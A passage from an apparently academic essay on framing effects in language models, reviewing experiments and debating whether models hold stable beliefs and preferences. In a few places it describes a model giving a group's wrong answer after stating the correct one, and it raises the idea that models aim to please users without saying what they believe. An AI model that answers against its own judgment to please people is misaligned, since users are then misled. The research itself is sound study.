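| Textbook disease problem | 2 | 62 |
| Invented story | 2 | 79 |

The model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings when nothing identified the experiment. When the instructions named the experiment, the model chose the sure option in the textbook problem 99% of the time for gains and 38% of the time for losses. Naming the experiment was therefore enough to create the effect in this model.

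The model can't just have been repeating the published percentages, because the gap was larger for the invented story, which has none. It may have learned more generally that participants in framing experiments are supposed to switch, and behaved accordingly. Bose's version of a well-known conformity experiment fits this explanation. Several scripted participants all give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines. The model never gave their answer until the instructions named the experiment, and then it gave it 83% of the time. In some replies it stated the correct answer before giving the group's.

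Another sentence in the instructions could reverse the framing effect. When Bose told the model that it was sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, and that this was a framing experiment, it gambled more often under gain wording than under loss wording, by 32 points in the textbook problem and 46 in the invented one. The model may have treated both the experiment's name and the character description as instructions about how to answer. Bose tested only one model, with one scenario of each kind, and didn't try a false label. If calling the disease problem a test of something else also changed the answers, that would suggest the model follows labels without necessarily recognising the experiment.

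A model's familiarity with a published problem can hide a weakness as well as produce one. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) examined Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities for other software to use. One problem asked whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely than the first. Jev answered the famous published version correctly in all 500 runs and an edited version wrongly in all 500. Testing only the published version would have missed the error.

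Jev's framing results were also misleading. On the original problem, it chose the sure option in every run under gain wording and in 97% under loss wording, so it looked almost immune. But the probability it assigned to the gamble rose from about 5% under gain wording to about 40% under loss wording. Jev chooses whichever option has the higher probability, so its choice doesn't change as long as the gamble stays below 50%. On an edited version of the problem, loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points, reversing the usual effect.

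In the card experiment, once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read the cards, nearly all of their remaining gap came from one sentence, "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 took the sure option in 73% of runs with that sentence and GPT-4o in 66%, while both took it in at least 96.7% of runs in every other scenario. That scenario most resembles the disease problem, so the models may have been reproducing a familiar pattern, or the mention of deaths may have influenced them independently. Testing a less famous story that also mentions deaths could help distinguish these explanations.

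### Restating the question

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on their 32 conversational scenarios:

| Condition | Advice changed with the wording |
| --- | --- |
| No remedy | 34.2% |
| Instruction to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities restated in one standard sentence | 6.7% |

The standard sentence gives the chance that the plan will lead to a positive outcome and then the chance that it will not. It is a canonical representation of the kind Tversky and Kahneman described, but the experimenters supplied it, so the model didn't have to construct it.

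The second remedy works so well because it removes the difference between the prompts. "A 60% chance that it will" and "a 40% chance that it will not" become the same sentence, so the only disagreement left should be random variation between runs. The 6.7% is about the same as the 7.1% for repeated runs of one wording. This step is useful in a program that gives advice, but it doesn't make the model better at treating equivalent descriptions alike. The instruction is a better test of that, and with it the advice still changed in more than a fifth of cases.

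Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, tested eight small open models on questions about social stereotypes, some worded positively and some negatively. The questions gave too little information to answer, so the correct response was that the answer was unknown. On one benchmark, the models' answers showed about twice as much bias under negative wording. Lim and colleagues then had each model restate the question with the opposite wording, write itself guidelines on fairness and revise its answer, which reduced the gap between the wordings by 92%.

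The method also reduced the bias itself by 93%. With so little bias left under either wording, the gap between wordings had to be small, so the models may have become fairer without becoming less sensitive to wording. Some of the pairs also aren't equivalent. "Men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men" express related stereotypes, but one could be true and the other false.

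A standard sentence also has to put one of the two chances first, and Zhang and colleagues' example starts with the chance of success. They don't report what happens when the chance of failure comes first. If reversing the order also changed the model's advice, that advice would still depend on which of several equivalent wordings was chosen as the standard.

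## Do framing effects count against attributing beliefs and preferences to language models?

The framing effects in these experiments don't by themselves show that language models lack beliefs or preferences, because people show them too. Tversky and Kahneman's students chose different programmes under equivalent wordings, and physicians' choice between surgery and radiation depended on whether they read about survival or death. Nobody concludes that those physicians had no beliefs about lung cancer. The argument that a system with a real preference would choose the same programme under any equivalent wording is therefore either wrong or relies on some difference between people and models.

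Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list the usual complaints about models: they act differently under different framings, their actions don't match their stated beliefs, and their probabilities are inconsistent. They reply that the same is true of people.

A critic could conclude, more narrowly, that a model probably has no preference between the two programmes if it takes the sure one under one wording and the gamble under the other, and nothing else in its behaviour favours either. That seems right, as it was for Nora, but the model may still have other preferences.

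A critic could also say that models are much more changeable than people. Chandramouli and Gernand gave their four scenarios to 198 students as well as to the models. When students had read at most one information card, they chose the sure option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% of the time in the loss scenarios. That 19-point gap is smaller than any of the models' gaps without cards. But the students always saw the outbreak and the fund first, as gains, and the storm and the wildfire last, as losses, so their gap also reflects topic and order. Even if the difference between models and people were reliable, the critic would still have to say how much change is too much for attributing beliefs and preferences.

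A better reply is that we have plenty of other evidence that people have beliefs and preferences. The physicians treat patients, buy houses and regret mistakes, and the case for their having beliefs would hardly change if they showed no framing effects. The critic may say that we have little evidence about a model besides its answers. This worry is reasonable, but it is mainly about the lack of other evidence, and framing effects are only a small part of it.

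### Could a model infer something from the wording?

A patient who rates a treatment more highly when told that 85% of patients survive than when told that 15% die may be inferring from the wording that it is better than the usual treatments. A language model could have learned to make the same inference, because people wrote most of its training text and their wording depends on what they are comparing things with. For example, if writers tend to call a glass half empty when it used to be full, a model that learns this pattern will predict their sentences better, and training rewards better predictions.

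There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that tests whether models make this inference, but studies of related abilities make it plausible that they do. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a party game in which a speaker gives a clue to a hidden number between 0 and 100, on a scale such as hot to cold. For the number 70, one speaker's clue was "early winter", and people guessed 76 on average. The best models guessed about as accurately as people did. But clues such as "early winter" and "iced coffee" differ in meaning, so the game doesn't show that models learn anything from a speaker's choice between two equivalent descriptions.

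Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models both as listeners, judging whether a remark was appropriate, and as speakers, producing one. One task involved choices like "a sun" or "the sun", where "a" wrongly suggests there are several. Many models did much better as listeners than as speakers, and judging an item correctly didn't reliably predict getting it right as a speaker.

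An experiment on framing should therefore test the model separately as a speaker and as a listener. As a speaker, it would read that half of patients survive a new treatment and that either 30% or 70% survived the old one, then describe the new treatment using either "survive" or "die". People tend to mention the larger group, so the example makes the two groups equal. As a listener, it would read one of the two descriptions in a new conversation and estimate the old treatment's survival rate. In other conversations it would rate the new treatment, sometimes after being told the old survival rate.

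At least three things could produce a framing effect in the ratings. The model might infer something from the wording, respond to the tone of the words, or follow a learned script for framing experiments, as Bose's results suggest. These explanations predict different results:

| Test | Inference | Tone | Learned script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the old survival rate | Lower after "survive" | No difference | No difference |
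| Rate the treatment, old rate unknown | Higher after "survive" | Higher after "survive" | Higher after "survive" |
| Rate the treatment, old rate supplied | Little difference | Higher after "survive" | Higher after "survive" |
| Rate the treatment, experiment named | Same gap as before | Same gap as before | Bigger gap |

The speaker test shows only whether the model has learned to vary its own wording as people do. The listener tests matter more here, because a listener can draw sound inferences from other people's habits without sharing them. If the model still gave higher ratings after "survive" when it knew a computer had picked the word at random, that wouldn't set it apart from people, since Leong's students did the same with the basketball player.

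Existing results fit more than one explanation. Zhang and colleagues had their models rate the risk of each plan on a five-point scale, and the ratings averaged 0.285 points higher when the user mentioned the chance of failure. The models may have inferred from the wording that the user had doubts, or they may have responded only to the negative words. Even clear evidence of inference would justify only attribute framing effects, since nobody has shown that describing outcomes as lives saved gives a person or a model a reason to choose the sure programme.

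### Would a small improvement settle the choice?

We would need evidence that a model has values, and that they leave the two options unranked, before we could excuse its framing effects on the ground that its preferences are incomplete. The small-improvement test is easier to run on a model than on a person, because an experimenter can ask about the original and improved options in hundreds of separate conversations.

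Suppose a model takes the sure programme, which saves 200 people, in half of all runs. The experimenter now raises the number to 201. A model that had been exactly indifferent, and had chosen at random for that reason, should now take the sure programme every time. If it still takes it about half the time, it may have no ranking of the two programmes, but its answers may also just be noisy. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, describe models' choices with a formula that allows for noise:

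P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average value the model places on an outcome, σ is how much that value varies between answers, and Φ (the normal distribution function) turns the result into a probability. If both programmes have a μ of 0 and a σ of 1, the model picks each half the time. If the extra life raises the sure programme's μ to 0.1, the model picks that programme in only 53% of runs. So a noisy model with a complete ranking would look much like a model with a gap in its ranking.

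To tell them apart, the experimenter could ask the model to choose between saving 201 people for certain and saving 200 for certain. With the same numbers, the formula predicts it would pick 201 only 53% of the time. If it picks 201 every time, it is responding reliably to the extra life, even though that life doesn't settle its choice between the sure programme and the gamble. That would be good evidence of a gap like the one in the woman's ranking of flats.

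A gap in the model's preferences can explain the framing effect only if the model also reliably chooses the sure programme under both wordings once that programme saves enough people. A system that tossed a coin for every question would not be swayed by a small improvement either, but it would also toss a coin between the gamble and saving 500 people for certain.

Mazeika and colleagues report that preferences become more complete in larger models. However, they measure completeness by how confidently a model picks one outcome and how consistent it is across variations of the same question. The models had to answer A or B, so they couldn't leave a pair unranked. Zhang and colleagues' models could answer "uncertain", and nearly all the changes in their advice were to or from that answer. We would expect this if the models' preferences were incomplete, but it is at least as plausible that "uncertain"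 means the user hasn't provided enough information.

### What stays the same when the answers change?

People who construct a preference while answering may still have settled values, like the woman who cared mainly about her commute. For a model, the corresponding question is whether anything stays fixed across prompts. In a survey of the arguments about whether language models have beliefs and desires, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have them. They cite Shanahan and others, who note that slightly changing a question can make a model behave very differently. They also cite Millière, who argued in 2025 that the methods developers use to shape models' behaviour produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt.

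Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number, a degree of belief, could account for a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases from each of three areas:

- whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease
- whether a particular player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles
- which of two groups in a social science experiment will have the higher average result

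Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case. They wanted a probability in some and a decision in others. Some of the decision questions included a rule, which they stated in three equivalent ways. For example, they could tell the model to act if the probability was above 33%, to count a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to treat acting as a bet at 2:1 odds.

They inferred the model's degree of belief from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. A single number could encode any pattern of answers if the formula were flexible enough, so they required the chance of a given decision to rise or fall steadily with the degree of belief. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in answers. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Predictions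 for these models stayed accurate when the researchers worded the rule in a way they hadn't used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable.

The method can also detect a shared belief behind conflicting answers. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which it should accept. If it accepts such bets whenever, and only when, it gives the event at least an 80% chance, an observer can still learn about its beliefs from its bets, because the bets and the stated probabilities depend on the same underlying estimate. Smolin and Wilder found signs of this in some of the less capable models.

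These results are good evidence that capable models' answers to factual questions reflect something stable. They are weaker evidence about preferences, because the instructions often told the models what to aim for.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the preferences of 23 models by having them choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced a circle, in which a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a circle about a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as they get larger.

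The students who priced unpleasant noises could keep their prices in order by remembering earlier ones. Mazeika and colleagues sampled their models' choices independently, so memory can't explain why those choices were orderly. But a model could also produce an orderly ranking by predicting what a typical person would choose.

Rewording the questions might also produce a different but equally orderly ranking, as changing the order of the noises did with the students' prices. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, which averages out order effects before the test for circles. A model that always picked the first outcome would therefore appear indifferent between every pair. They report that larger models were more consistent across variations of a comparison, but the low rate of circles isn't itself evidence that the ranking would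 stay the same if the questions were reworded.

### Whose preference is it?

A person has one body and one memory, so it is usually clear whose preference a framing experiment is about, but a single language model can hold thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each. Bose reversed the framing effect by giving his model a different character description.

Smolin and Wilder discuss three things that might hold a belief: the underlying model, the model in one conversation, and the model while playing a certain character. To compare the first two, they let a model reason about a case, split the conversation into branches, and measured the belief in each. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the model reasoned, so its beliefs in one conversation may differ from those of the underlying model.

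Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation could involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Someone who asks for a poem one day and a game of chess the next has dealt with two agents, and the second has no interest in poetry. On this view, a model that chooses the sure programme in one conversation and the gamble in another is no more inconsistent than two students who chose differently in Tversky and Kahneman's study.

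The suggestion that a question's wording helps to create the agent who answers it escapes the problem too easily, because no difference between conversations could then count against that agent's having a settled preference. Apart from chance variation, conversations that differ only in wording show how one system responds to each version from the same starting state, which psychologists can't observe in a person. The suggestion is more convincing if the preference lasts. A model that picked the sure programme should keep defending it later in the conversation, and should still choose it when the user starts talking about deaths.

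Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. Bose's results fit this idea fairly well, since his model showed a clear framing effect only when the instructions named the experiment. But almost any answer could be what a model thought the user wanted, so the idea needs to predict answers in advance. For instance, it should predict that a model will stop changing its advice when told to ignore the wording, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment that instruction removed only about a third of the changes. So either pleasing the user isn't the whole explanation, or the models couldn't follow the instruction.

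### Consistency without preferences

Passing every framing test wouldn't show that a model has preferences either. A short program could pass them all by taking probabilities and payoffs from a table, multiplying them and picking the option with the higher total. Wording can't affect the program because its input contains no words, and it would do the same calculation whether the payoffs were lives, dollars or bottle tops.

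Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply interpretationism to language models. An interpretationist might credit even the short program with a simple preference for higher totals, because that assumption predicts what it does. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasise, interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes without being conscious or intelligent. But if the program has this preference, it does so because it reliably picks higher totals. Ignoring the wording would not be enough, since a program that answered "uncertain" to all of Zhang and colleagues' prompts would also ignore the wording.

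When the prompt didn't name the experiment, Bose's model took the sure option almost every time under both wordings. It may have preferred that option, or it may have had a habit of picking whatever was certain. An experimenter could find out which by reducing the number of people saved for certain from 200 to 5. A model that cared about saving lives should then switch to the gamble.

The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested behaved much like the short program. Their choices correlated at between 0.86 and 1 with those of an imaginary chooser who cares only about average payoffs. For people the correlation was 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to choose differently from such a chooser. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key difference between reasoning and conversational models.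 This training more likely taught the models to calculate averages than gave them preferences they had lacked.

The short program also does nothing outside its one task that a preference would help to explain. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) looks for such behaviour in language agents, which combine a language model with a written record of memories and plans. In one case, agents brought about a Valentine's Day party, and it would be very hard to explain their behaviour without mentioning the party as a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein see similar evidence in coding agents, which break a task into steps, test their work and revise their plans when something fails. But they note that these agents get their goals from a user's instructions and start each session without memories, so the agents don't build up a lasting set of beliefs.

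### Looking inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's beliefs. Researchers often learn what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts or offering them bets, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. They therefore propose searching a model's internal activity for something that represents whether a sentence is true. They would call it belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions:

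- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it is logically consistent and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** it works the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing text.

Framing effects bear most directly on coherence, which Herrmann and Levinstein treat as a matter of degree because people aren't perfectly coherent either. They also argue that coherence isn't enough for belief, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a representation of what is true.

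A measurement may also be unstable because the measuring method is flawed. Levinstein and Herrmann tested a method for reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity. Its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The method had probably been detecting something that coincided with truth in the original sentences, so its failure isn't evidence that the model's beliefs were unstable.

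A more reliable method could help show which of a model's judgments a framing effect changes. Suppose a model has the same internal representation of the survival rate after reading "85% survive" as after reading "15% die", but rates the treatment differently. The wording would then affect its opinion of the treatment, or its guess about other treatments, but not its estimate of how many patients live.

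Researchers would still need to connect that representation to what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether an internal state can count as a belief if it doesn't guide behaviour stably across prompts, and *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that internal evidence isn't enough without behavioural evidence. If the model believes that 85% of patients survive, it should be able to use that figure in other tasks, such as estimating that about 30 out of 200 patients will die, whichever wording it is given.
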